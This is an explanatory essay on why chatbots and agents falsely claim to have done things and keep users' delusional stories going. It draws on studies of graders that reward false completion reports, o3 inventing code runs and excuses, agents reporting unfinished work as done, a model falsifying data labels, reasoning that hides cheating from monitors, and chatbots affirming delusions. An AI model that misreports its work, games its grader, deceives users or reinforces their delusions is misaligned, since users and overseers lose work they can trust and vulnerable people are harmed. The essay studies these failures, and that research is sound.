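If a grader catches 30% of false reports, a false report earns an average reward of 0.7 and an honest one earns 0.2. Training will favour false reports until the grader catches more than 80% of them.

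Suppose the developer notices the problem and sets a penalty of −1 for a false report that the grader catches. The expected reward is now 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, still twice what honesty earns. If the developer also raises the reward for the honest answer to 0.5, honesty finally wins. In general, with a reward h for honesty and a penalty p for getting caught, the false report pays whenever

q < (1 − h) / (1 + p)

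A grader can catch a fair share of false reports and still train a model to make them. Catching more of them helps, and so does scoring honest refusals higher, though if that score is too high, the model will start refusing things it could have done. The model doesn't need to intend any of this, because training strengthens whatever scored well.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that judge models took confident closing language as evidence that an agent had finished its task. False reports contain the same language, and the more assured they sound, the less likely such a judge is to catch them. This is how a low q could arise. Advani tested the judges as detectors, not as graders in training, so the result doesn't show that any company trained its model this way.

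Independent tests suggest that developers differ greatly in how well they handle the wider problem of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the assigned task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, measured rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Reward hacking covers more than false reports, so these are not rates of invented actions. Still, the gap suggests that the behaviour is not inevitable in capable models.

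### Transluce's study of o3

The best-known investigation of invented actions is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in April 2025 by Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab. The researchers tested o3, an OpenAI model that writes out reasoning before it answers, in conversations where it had no tool for running code. They first chatted with o3 themselves. They then had another language model play the user and press o3 for details across many more conversations, and used software to search the transcripts for patterns.

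A user asked o3 for a large random prime number. o3 gave a number that it claimed to have generated and tested with Python code, but the number was not prime. When the user pointed this out, o3 said it had miscopied the number. It had made up both the code and the copying error. Elsewhere, o3 claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the result into its reply.

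Transluce proposed several causes. A model learns from human text, in which people own laptops and run code on them. Graders may reward a convincing account of work that they cannot check. Training may also encourage the model to agree with the user's assumptions. OpenAI trained o3 to use tools, so statements such as "I ran this in Python" may have been true in training and may persist when the model runs without Python.

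Another proposed cause applies only to models that write out their reasoning. OpenAI's software removed o3's reasoning from the context before the next turn. When a user then asked how o3 had reached an answer, the model could only produce a plausible account of how someone might have got from the question to the answer.

To test these ideas, the researchers compared several OpenAI models. They found that the reasoning models made false claims about using code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which have no separate reasoning stage. This suggests that something in how OpenAI trained or ran its reasoning models contributed to the problem. The comparison cannot show whether the cause was the removal of the reasoning, the rewards or the missing tools, because all three set the reasoning models apart. As outsiders, the researchers could not retrain o3 with a stricter grader, so the causes remained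 hypotheses.

### False reports of finished work in 2026

OpenAI has since tested for the problem directly. In one test reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company gave models a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and measured how often the final message failed to disclose that the tool was unavailable. The rate was 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

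A second test, on programming tasks, counts misleading statements in the model's final message, including false claims of completed actions, tool access and ongoing background work. GPT-5.6 Sol made them at about four times Astra's rate. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in OpenAI's products, so neither test measures how often ordinary users would encounter dishonesty.

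OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of text to the grading of replies. That fits the account of rewards above. But the company changed many things at once, so nobody outside it can tell how much the grading contributed. It is also unclear how far to trust a company's tests of its own product. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always explain its evaluations properly.

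Outside researchers have also found agents reporting unfinished work as finished, though nobody had pressured the agents or told them to lie. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with evidence of what the agents had done.

Advani used AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps whose database shows whether the agent did the job. Some agents explicitly declare when they have finished. These agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

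An agent can also act on a single false sentence it wrote itself. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a "Pay" button and reported a payment confirmation message that had never appeared. The agent then created real calendar events for the reservation, using details it had never seen. In another run, an agent told the user that a supervisor would be in touch within one business day, which closely resembles what ChatGPT told Brooks and Shamblin.

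*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' complaints about agents, including posts on Reddit. Misreported actions account for 10.3% of the complaints, and false accounts of the agent's own tools or abilities for 3.1%. One user complained that an agent had wrongly claimed it could send email. These figures cover only the false reports that users caught and complained about. Researchers who read the sessions themselves can also find those that users missed. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour that the researchers found.

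### Error, guess or lie

People who read these figures disagree about what to call the behaviour. A model may make a false report because it mistakenly treats a missing tool as present. It may be guessing, producing the answer the user seems to want without any check on whether it is true. Or it may be deceiving the user. Anthropic treats lying by a model as generating statements that the model believes to be false. This standard is hard to meet because it requires evidence about what the model believes as well as what it wrote.

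All three explanations produce the same false sentence, so researchers can't tell from the sentence alone which one applies. But the explanations predict different results when researchers change the conditions.

| Test | Error about abilities | Guessing | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the model's tools and limits in the context | False reports mostly stop | Some stop | They continue where they bring an advantage |
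| Read the model's written reasoning | It treats the missing tool as available | It never raises the question | It acknowledges that the act didn't happen, and the reply claims that it did |
| Ask again where nothing depends on the answer | The same false answer | Answers that vary from run to run | The true answer |

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes a model's honesty from its accuracy. Many leading models lied under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so knowing the facts better does not guarantee that a model will report them truthfully.

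Experiments strongly support the explanation that these false reports are errors. Tang and colleagues added a short paragraph to the model's context stating as plain fact that it could not act between messages, remember past conversations or contact anyone. In the setup without tools, failures fell from 45.9% of replies to 25.0%. Agents also report a tool failure honestly when the software marks it as one. Together, these findings suggest that many false reports come from missing information.

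But a quarter of the replies still failed after the models had been told the truth about themselves, and guessing is probably the better explanation for these failures. Small models may make poor use of such facts, but when Tang and colleagues explicitly told the models never to promise or claim an act without a tool call behind it, the failure rate fell by 40.6 percentage points, to roughly 5%. The models could evidently avoid most false reports, though without an instruction they tended to give the reply that satisfied the request.

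The overclaiming that Smyth and colleagues found suggests the same thing. An agent's context normally contains its own tool calls, so their agents probably had the information that some of the work was unfinished. Advani also found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents declared themselves finished after very little exploration, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate deception. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) examined 3,600 responses by six models to tasks they could not complete. A structured policy on how to report failures was associated with far fewer false claims of success, and the responses remained useful.

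The argument that models deceive users rests on cases where their written reasoning or behaviour shows more than carelessness. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers asked o1-preview for a brownie recipe with online references. Its reasoning acknowledged that it could not open web addresses, but it went ahead without telling the user, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving*. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries for users often omitted what its reasoning had described as cheating, Forkast reports.

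Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, has measured how often models take covert actions across 24 test environments. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives average rates of 5.12% for o3, 2.46% for GPT-5 and 28.36% for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. In one of the tests, the model takes measurements and must report them to an auditor, so Apollo can compare the reported figures with the ones the model received.

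Apollo later gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. When the prompts explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, compared with the roughly 34 cases expected at the earlier rate. Random errors shouldn't depend on their consequences, so this is some evidence that Astra chose to falsify the labels, although a warning about harm might also make a model more careful.

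That evidence comes from tests that gave the model something to gain or protect, so it doesn't easily apply to a chatbot that tells a distressed man it has alerted the safety team. Published accounts of the Brooks transcript mention no reasoning in which ChatGPT noted that it couldn't escalate the conversation and then decided to claim otherwise. Error combined with guessing is enough to explain what it wrote. The evidence doesn't establish that ChatGPT lied to Brooks, though "lied" may fairly describe how it felt to him.

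Distinguishing deception from an honest mistake may become harder. The clearest sign of deception is written reasoning that contradicts the reply, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also has more control over how it writes that reasoning. When OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular way, such as in alternating capitals, Astra complied in 60.9% of moderate-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Innocent-looking reasoning from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it would be from an earlier one.

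## Why an invented story continues and grows

A chatbot's false claim stays in the context and shapes its later replies. Suppose the woman asks which federal contractor owns the grey van. A company name is a likely continuation, so the chatbot writes one. She asks why that company would care about her, and the chatbot supplies a motive. Her questions are reasonable, but each answer adds to the story and gives her something new to ask about.

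Nothing in the context marks "The van belongs to a federal contractor" as a guess, so the model has the same text to work from whether the claim came from a register or was invented.

### A toy calculation

The messages about the van could belong to a factual conversation with a worried person or to the opening of a spy thriller. A simple way to picture the model's next words is as a mixture of the two readings:

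P(next words | context) = P(thriller | context) × P(next words | thriller, context) + P(factual | context) × P(next words | factual, context)

As the context becomes more like a thriller, the first term gets more weight and the chatbot becomes more likely to write what a thriller would contain.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. At the start, the odds of the thriller reading are 1 to 99. Each turn, meaning one message from the user and one reply, contains text that is twice as likely in a thriller as in a factual conversation. By Bayes' rule, which tells how evidence changes odds, the odds then double with every turn:

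odds after n turns = (1/99) × 2ⁿ

After five turns the odds are 32 to 99, so the thriller reading has a probability of about 24%. After seven turns it is slightly more likely than not, at 56%. After ten turns the odds are 1,024 to 99, or about 10 to 1, although each turn only doubled them.

The calculation shows why the chatbot's own replies matter. When the chatbot writes a sentence that belongs in a thriller, that sentence makes the thriller reading more likely at the next turn, even though nobody has learned anything new about the van. The calculation is simplified, because a real model doesn't store a number labelled "thriller" and real turns don't all have the same effect.

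Consistency can also keep a chatbot's responses safe. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a simulated conversation in which a model refused to be the user's soulmate and offered crisis contacts. As the user's messages became more delusional, the model kept offering help with increasing urgency.

### The same model with short and long histories

Researchers can test whether history has this effect by giving a model the same prompt with and without that history. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses the term "belief shift" for a change in what the model answers or does once context has built up.

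*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. Each model received a conversation up to a certain user message and wrote the next reply, which a judge model scored. When the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

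Longer histories usually contain more delusional replies for a model to copy, so the researchers also controlled for how many had already occurred. The share of delusional replies was still about 4 percentage points higher after a further 100 messages. So something else about long conversations seems to matter too, perhaps their tone or the apparent closeness of the relationship.

A longer conversation history does not make every model worse. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same 116-turn conversation. One of the researchers had produced it with GPT-5.0 Instant by playing Lee, a vulnerable user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Each model answered the same test messages with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116, and human raters scored the replies.

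GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro scored high on risk and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly when the history was longer. Both groups received the same delusional material, but the safer models treated it as a sign that Lee needed help.

Because these are experiments, they show that the conversation history itself changes what a model writes. But another model had written the earlier replies, so they don't show that each model would have got into such a conversation on its own.

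Neither experiment separates the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages from the effect of the user's. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) comes closer, though it tested ordinary tasks, not delusions. On one set of tasks, GPT-5-mini answered 56.1% correctly when it had the full conversation and 69.2% when the software left out the assistant's earlier turns. A model's earlier replies can evidently keep it from correcting a mistake.

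Developers can't solve this by making models ignore the conversation, because earlier messages usually improve the answers. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), 44.7% of answers differed materially depending on whether the model received the whole conversation or only the last message. Answers based on the whole conversation scored higher on average, 3.80 out of 4 against 3.31.

### Cues, genre and role-play

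A story usually begins with a cue from the user, which can be slight. In *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, Nicholls told Futurism that Lee started with "something a lot more like curiosity around eccentric but harmless ideas". The van is one such cue, as is asking whether a chatbot is conscious.

The story's details may then come from thrillers. Models have learned from many thrillers, in which people run licence plates, contacts go silent and meetings happen at fixed times, so a fluent continuation will tend to include a place and a time. That would explain why Gemini gave Jonathan Gavalas a door code. This is an inference from how models learn and from the transcripts, and nobody has tested it by retraining Gemini without spy fiction.

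There is more direct evidence that treating a conversation as role-play can let a model make false statements. Moore's team read the written reasoning of a large Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. In one case, it reasoned that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

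The histories in that test came from people who had experienced delusions. In its reasoning, the model treated its reply as part of a story, but the person reading it might well have taken it as fact. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that some real conversations seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into belief.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

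A chatbot could interrupt the story at any turn by disagreeing, but sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, makes that less likely. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and it began to withdraw the update three days later.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the one that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from the company's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

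The rollback did not end the problem. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres had their conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Gavalas used another company's chatbot.

Sycophancy covers at least two behaviours. Nicholls and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, distinguish open praise from a subtler mirroring of the user's view of the world. The April update made open praise famous, but a chatbot that never flatters the user can still agree that someone in the van is watching the house.

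But agreement explains only part of these stories. Brooks did not ask ChatGPT to confirm that an agency was watching him, and Gavalas had no opinion about door codes for Gemini to agree with. Moore and colleagues found that more conversation history made delusional replies more common but had no detectable effect on sycophancy.

### Characters set by the developer

Developers can also give a chatbot a persona for which invented claims are in character. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that the website of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had exposed the system prompts for several characters, including a romantic companion called Ani and a "crazy conspiracist". The conspiracist had wild theories about everything, and its instructions included keeping the user engaged with follow-up questions.

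A system prompt normally stays in the context for the whole conversation, so it influences every reply in the same direction. In the toy calculation, a conspiracist prompt might start the odds at 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 99. A single twofold push would then make the thriller more likely, at 2 to 1.

A companion persona leads to such claims less directly. If the character is a devoted partner, the chatbot is more likely to write loyal and protective sentences, and an affectionate one like "I've been watching over you" also falsely claims that it can observe the user. This link is an inference, because nobody has published a controlled comparison of how often companion and ordinary personas make such claims.

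The general effect of personas on safety is well established. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) gave three open models prompts that assigned them a character likely to comply with a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the character.

### Drift from the default persona

A chatbot can also change character without being asked. Lu's team, which included researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs of this inside the models.

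As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers told each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role. They also recorded the activations when the model answered as its normal self, a helpful AI assistant. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the normal assistant:

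v = average(assistant) − average(roles)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space that the researchers call the Assistant Axis. How far a reply's activations lie along this axis indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default persona.

The researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end to check that the direction affects behaviour. Qwen, which normally gave its real name when told to act as a debugger, now introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. When pushed further, some models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. A model far from its default persona is therefore more likely to invent a life for itself, and it can then claim to have done things as that character.

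The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. In conversations about programming and writing, the three models stayed close to the assistant end. They drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about the nature of AI. Both subjects are common in delusional spirals.

The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. The model's position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, and drift was sometimes easy to reverse. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to its normal range after it had been playing an insider-trading broker. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs.

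This seems to conflict with the idea that an invented story sustains itself. Lu and colleagues point out that the user's latest message is itself a response to everything before it, which partly explains the conflict. The axis also measures the chatbot's character, not whether its claims are true, so a chatbot can return to the voice of a calm assistant and keep giving careful advice about a contractor that does not exist.

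### Limiting the drift inside the model

Lu's team tested whether holding the activations in place would improve the replies. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations h only when they fall below a threshold τ along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis. Suppose v has length 1 and the threshold is 5. If a reply is at position 3, the bracket gives −2, and subtracting −2 times v moves the reply up to 5. At position 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

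The researchers set the threshold near the typical value for ordinary assistant replies and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to prompts that use a persona to obtain them fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall.

There is much less evidence on delusions. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they had found a new kind of mind in Qwen and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers sent the same user messages to the capped model, it responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. Since the messages were identical, the improvement came from the change inside the model.

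The example is only one conversation, with a simulated user. The three models studied were smaller than leading commercial ones and wrote no reasoning before answering. The study shows that drift can cause harmful replies, but it can't show how much drift contributed to what ChatGPT told Brooks or Gemini told Gavalas.

### Memory carries the story into a new chat

Starting a new conversation normally removes the story from the context, but saved memory can put it back. If the software has saved "user is under surveillance by a federal contractor", the next chat starts with that claim as a fact about the user, so the odds in the toy calculation no longer return to 1 to 99.

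A summary may also keep a claim and lose the retraction. *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026) found that models given a short summary of a user's history did about as well as models given the full history on most kinds of question. On questions about things the user had asked the assistant to forget, accuracy fell by 33.3 percentage points with the summary. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that the summary kept the original preference and dropped the request to forget it. If so, a chatbot could bring up the contractor again in a later conversation, even after a woman has written "ignore the contractor, I was being silly".

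That study deals with ordinary preferences, and direct evidence about memory and delusions is scarce. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Moore's team did not test memory. When they replayed the chat histories to GPT-4o, 50.3% of its replies were delusional, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Memory and hidden system prompts in the original product could explain some of the gap, as could the researchers' deliberate selection of conversations with harmful replies.

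### When the truck doesn't come

When the truck that Gavalas was waiting for did not arrive, the failed prediction should have ended the story. The plain explanation was that the truck had never existed, but Gemini blamed federal agents.

Although an empty car park is strong evidence that no truck is coming, the model is continuing a text, and the hero of a thriller could well say "there's no truck here". Suppose, in the toy calculation, that this sentence has a probability of 0.4 in a thriller and 0.5 in a factual conversation. The odds of the thriller reading then fall only from 10:1 to 8:1. That reading is still much more likely, and in a thriller a missed meeting usually means that the enemy has interfered.

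The explanation then becomes another premise. Once the conversation contains agents who can cancel a delivery, the chatbot can use them to explain the next failure, such as the door code that didn't work. ChatGPT similarly explained away the silence of the agencies Brooks had written to.

So far, the evidence for this pattern comes from transcripts and the allegations in a complaint. In the conversation that Nicholls's team used, Lee tries to alter reality and fails, but the study had no version without the attempt. A direct test would replay the same conversation with and without the failure and count how often the model admits that it made the story up.

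### Why "is this role-play?" may not end it

Even asking the model directly whether the story is real may not end the fiction, because a character in a thriller might ask the same question, and "No, this is real" is a natural reply from another character. The model has no separate record of when the fiction began, so its answer comes from the same context that produced the story.

The effect of an honest answer may not last. Suppose that after ten turns the user asks whether the story is real, and the chatbot replies that it invented everything. If this exchange divides the odds in favor of the thriller by eight, a far larger effect than any earlier turn had, they drop from about 10 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1. If the user then goes back to talking about the van, three turns that each double the odds bring them back to about 10 to 1.

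Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found a similar pattern with simulated users. He tried telling the models to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, and asking them to assess themselves. Each method led the models to disagree openly, but they affirmed the user's claims again within a few turns of the user returning to them. The models criticised the same claims correctly when he presented them alone.

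Luthra suspects that a brief correction can't outweigh a model's many earlier replies, but he has not tested that explanation. His samples were small, and he ran most of the experiments on one model. Still, his results fit the Gavalas transcripts, in which Gemini's reminders about role-play did not stop the story for long.

A chatbot can still back out of an invented story honestly after a long conversation. In the study by Nicholls and colleagues, the safer models often took responsibility for earlier mistakes in the conversation and used the established relationship to steer Lee towards help. They did this even though their context contained replies written by another model, which they had no way to distinguish from their own.

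### Influence in both directions

*The Dynamics of Delusion* examines whether the user or the chatbot keeps a delusion going in real conversations. Mehta's team analysed 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people, many of them from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A judge model labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

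The researchers then modelled how delusional messages raise the chance of later ones. For a chatbot's message, the equation is

log-odds of a delusional reply = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the user's delusional messages and z₂ is that of the chatbot's own. The β values set how much each influence counts. Each delusional message adds to z, and z shrinks by a fixed proportion with every turn:

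new z = e^(−λ) × (old z + number of new delusional messages)

A larger λ means the influence fades faster. A similar equation covers the user's messages, so there are four routes of influence in all. The half-life below is the number of turns it takes for a message's influence to fall by half, counting the turns of whoever is being influenced.

| Route | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
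|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot is strong but very brief. The chatbot's influence on itself is weaker at first, but it lasts long enough for the effects of successive messages to add up. On average, it is the largest of the four influences, and it roughly triples the odds of another delusional reply.

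With the average estimates, the equation gives the chatbot about a 7% chance of writing a delusional reply when no earlier message was delusional. One delusional message from the user raises that to about 21% for the next reply, and the effect has almost disappeared by the fifth reply. But if the chatbot has endorsed the delusion in every reply for a long stretch, the chance that it will do so again is about 81%, even if the user has stopped endorsing it.

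Mehta and colleagues argue that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more to sustain delusions than its mirroring of the user. This suggests that sycophancy gets too much of the blame. Developers often consider consistency desirable, and in most conversations it is.

The study is observational, however. It shows that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict later ones, but something else could cause both. If a conversation stays on the subject of secret powers for an hour, the chatbot's messages will resemble each other partly because the subject hasn't changed. The labels also contain errors. Measured against human raters, the judge model's precision was 0.75 for chatbot messages and 0.67 for users' messages. The finding about self-influence is more convincing because the experiments with edited histories support it.

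### Does the user drive the story?

Google argues that Gavalas steered Gemini back into the fiction. A more general form of this objection is that the chatbot is only the latest object of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* notes that people had delusions about radios that listened to them and satellites that spied on them well before chatbots existed.

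The user clearly influences how the story develops. In the simulations in *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language increased over the conversation when the simulated user was prone to it, and stayed level or fell slightly when the user was not. The largest β in Mehta's table is for the user's effect on the chatbot, and in the drift experiments the user's latest message largely determined the model's position.

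If the user alone drove the story, different models would respond to the same user in much the same way. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* by sending fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, regardless of how the models replied. The messages came from an imaginary man who starts out stressed and short of sleep and gradually becomes psychotic.

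Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3, while GPT-4o didn't do so until day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the Gavalas lawsuit, never did so in the 30 days. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually described the man's state in clinical terms but never suggested that he take a break from talking to them. Each model had only one conversation, so the exact days may differ in a repeat test, but the differences between models are too large to attribute to the man.

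The models also differed in what they added. Qubit's *Kiderült, hogy a nagy chatbotok közül melyek hajlamosabbak pszichózisba kergetni a felhasználóit* (2026), a Hungarian report on the Nicholls study, explains that GPT-4o tended to agree with Lee, Grok invented detailed additions, and Gemini tried to calm him while treating his delusion as real. Only Grok's kind of failure adds to the story, but all three leave it unchallenged. The companies have since replaced these models in their chatbots.

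Simulations can't settle whether a chatbot's replies change what the user believes. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), the user's paranoia increased the chatbot's and vice versa across 300 simulated conversations, but both sides were language models. Mehta's team found that a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted real conversations far better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. That is the best evidence so far from real users, but it depends on the order of messages. Randomly assigning people to a chatbot that feeds their delusions would give a clearer answer, but it would be unethical.

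## How often models make such claims

Mehta's team studied how delusional messages from users and chatbots feed each other. In a companion study of largely the same conversations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues also counted the false claims that chatbots made about themselves. They labelled 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically.

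Some of the 19 people answered a survey that asked for volunteers. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion, so any rate from this collection applies only to logs with such evidence. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

### A label for misrepresented abilities

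After reading the logs, the researchers settled on 28 codes, each describing one behaviour of the user or the chatbot, with examples of messages that fit and messages that don't. There were too many messages to label by hand, so a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, did most of the labelling. It read each message together with the three before it and scored how well a code fitted from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

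The code closest to real-world claims is "the assistant misrepresents its own capabilities". It applies when a chatbot claims or implies an ability or limit it doesn't have, such as being able to perform a physical task or read private data. It also applies when the chatbot is too certain about something nobody could verify, or makes a practical promise it can't be expected to keep, such as keeping information private. It excludes things the chatbot can do, like searching the internet, and claims too vague to have a concrete meaning, like "I must complete the unification".

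This code would cover claims such as "I ran the plate", or "I've just sent a report" from a chatbot that can't send one. But the researchers' example of a match is a chatbot describing physical intimacy with the user as though it had a body. Many of these logs contain romance, so such messages may make up a good part of the total.

The judge model flagged 83,342 messages for misrepresented abilities, with at least five in every log. On average across participants, it flagged 36.7% of the chatbot's messages. This average gives each participant equal weight, even though one contributed 121,415 messages and another only 125.

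### Correcting for false alarms

The figure of 36.7% is probably much too high. To check the judge model, the researchers took, for each code, ten messages it had flagged and ten random ones. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing the model's label, and they took the majority label as correct. Across all codes, the model's labels matched the majority's on 77.9% of the 560 messages, but it did much worse on misrepresented abilities. It had flagged 14 of the 20 messages for that code, and the human majority confirmed only five of them, a precision of 0.357.

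Cohen's kappa gives a similar picture. It measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The model and the people agreed on 11 of the 20 messages, or 0.55. Given how often each of them said yes, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.40, so

kappa = (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25

The kappa for all codes together was 0.566. When discussing the study's limits, Moore and colleagues give an even lower kappa for this code, 0.08, which doesn't match their table.

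The precision makes it possible to correct the headline figure. If f is the share of messages the model flags, p its precision and m the share of unflagged messages that are real cases it missed, then

true share = f × p + (1 − f) × m

People found no missed cases among the six messages that the model had left unflagged, so the best estimate of m is zero:

0.367 × 0.357 + 0.633 × 0 ≈ 0.13

About 13% of the chatbots' messages would then misrepresent their abilities. The same correction would reduce the raw count from 83,342 messages to about 30,000.

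The correction is imprecise because it rests on only 14 flagged messages. A standard 95% confidence interval for a precision of 5 out of 14 runs from about 16% to 61%, which puts the corrected share between roughly 6% and 22%. That range accounts for false alarms but not for missed cases. Six unflagged messages are too few to rule out misses, and if the model missed one real case in every 20 unflagged messages, the estimate would rise by about 3 percentage points.

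The human labels are also uncertain, since all three raters agreed on only 12 of the 20 messages. In one of the others, a chatbot told a user, "I feel your feet on the Earth". Two raters decided that this didn't misrepresent its abilities, but the researchers later concluded that it probably did. Counting that message as a match would raise the estimate from 13% to about 16%.

After correction, claims to be sentient may well have been more common than misrepresented abilities, although the uncorrected figures suggest the opposite by a wide margin. The judge model flagged claims of sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages. People confirmed 13 of the 14 messages it had flagged for sentience, so that figure falls only to about 20%.

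The finding that every log contained misrepresented abilities is more reliable, though not certain for the shortest logs. If a log had exactly five flagged messages, each with a 9 in 14 chance of being a false alarm, the chance that all five were false alarms would be about 11%.

### Do the claims make conversations longer?

The researchers also examined how long conversations continued after a message that matched a code. For each code, they fitted this equation:

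log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × match + β₂ × fraction completed + error

Here "match" is 1 if the message fits the code and 0 if it doesn't, and "fraction completed" is how far through the conversation the message comes. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of how long conversations typically continue after a matching message to how long they continue after another message at the same relative point. If β₁ were 0.69, for example, they would typically continue about twice as long after a matching message.

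Romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot predicted conversations that lasted more than twice as long. The code for chatbots misrepresenting their abilities was among the seven with the largest positive estimates for conversation length.

The same pattern would appear whether false claims kept people talking or long conversations produced the claims. Suppose that one conversation has 1,000 messages and the chatbot makes false claims throughout, because a story has had time to grow. Another has 20 messages and no such claims. Halfway through, the first has 500 messages left and the second has 10. The equation would link the claims to the extra length even if they didn't cause it.

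Differences between people could also produce a link between the chatbot's claims and longer conversations. The equation has no term for the individual participant, so someone who enjoys role-play and writes for hours would create such a link. Showing cause would require an experiment that changed only the chatbot's claims.

### Watchers and errands in the 19 logs

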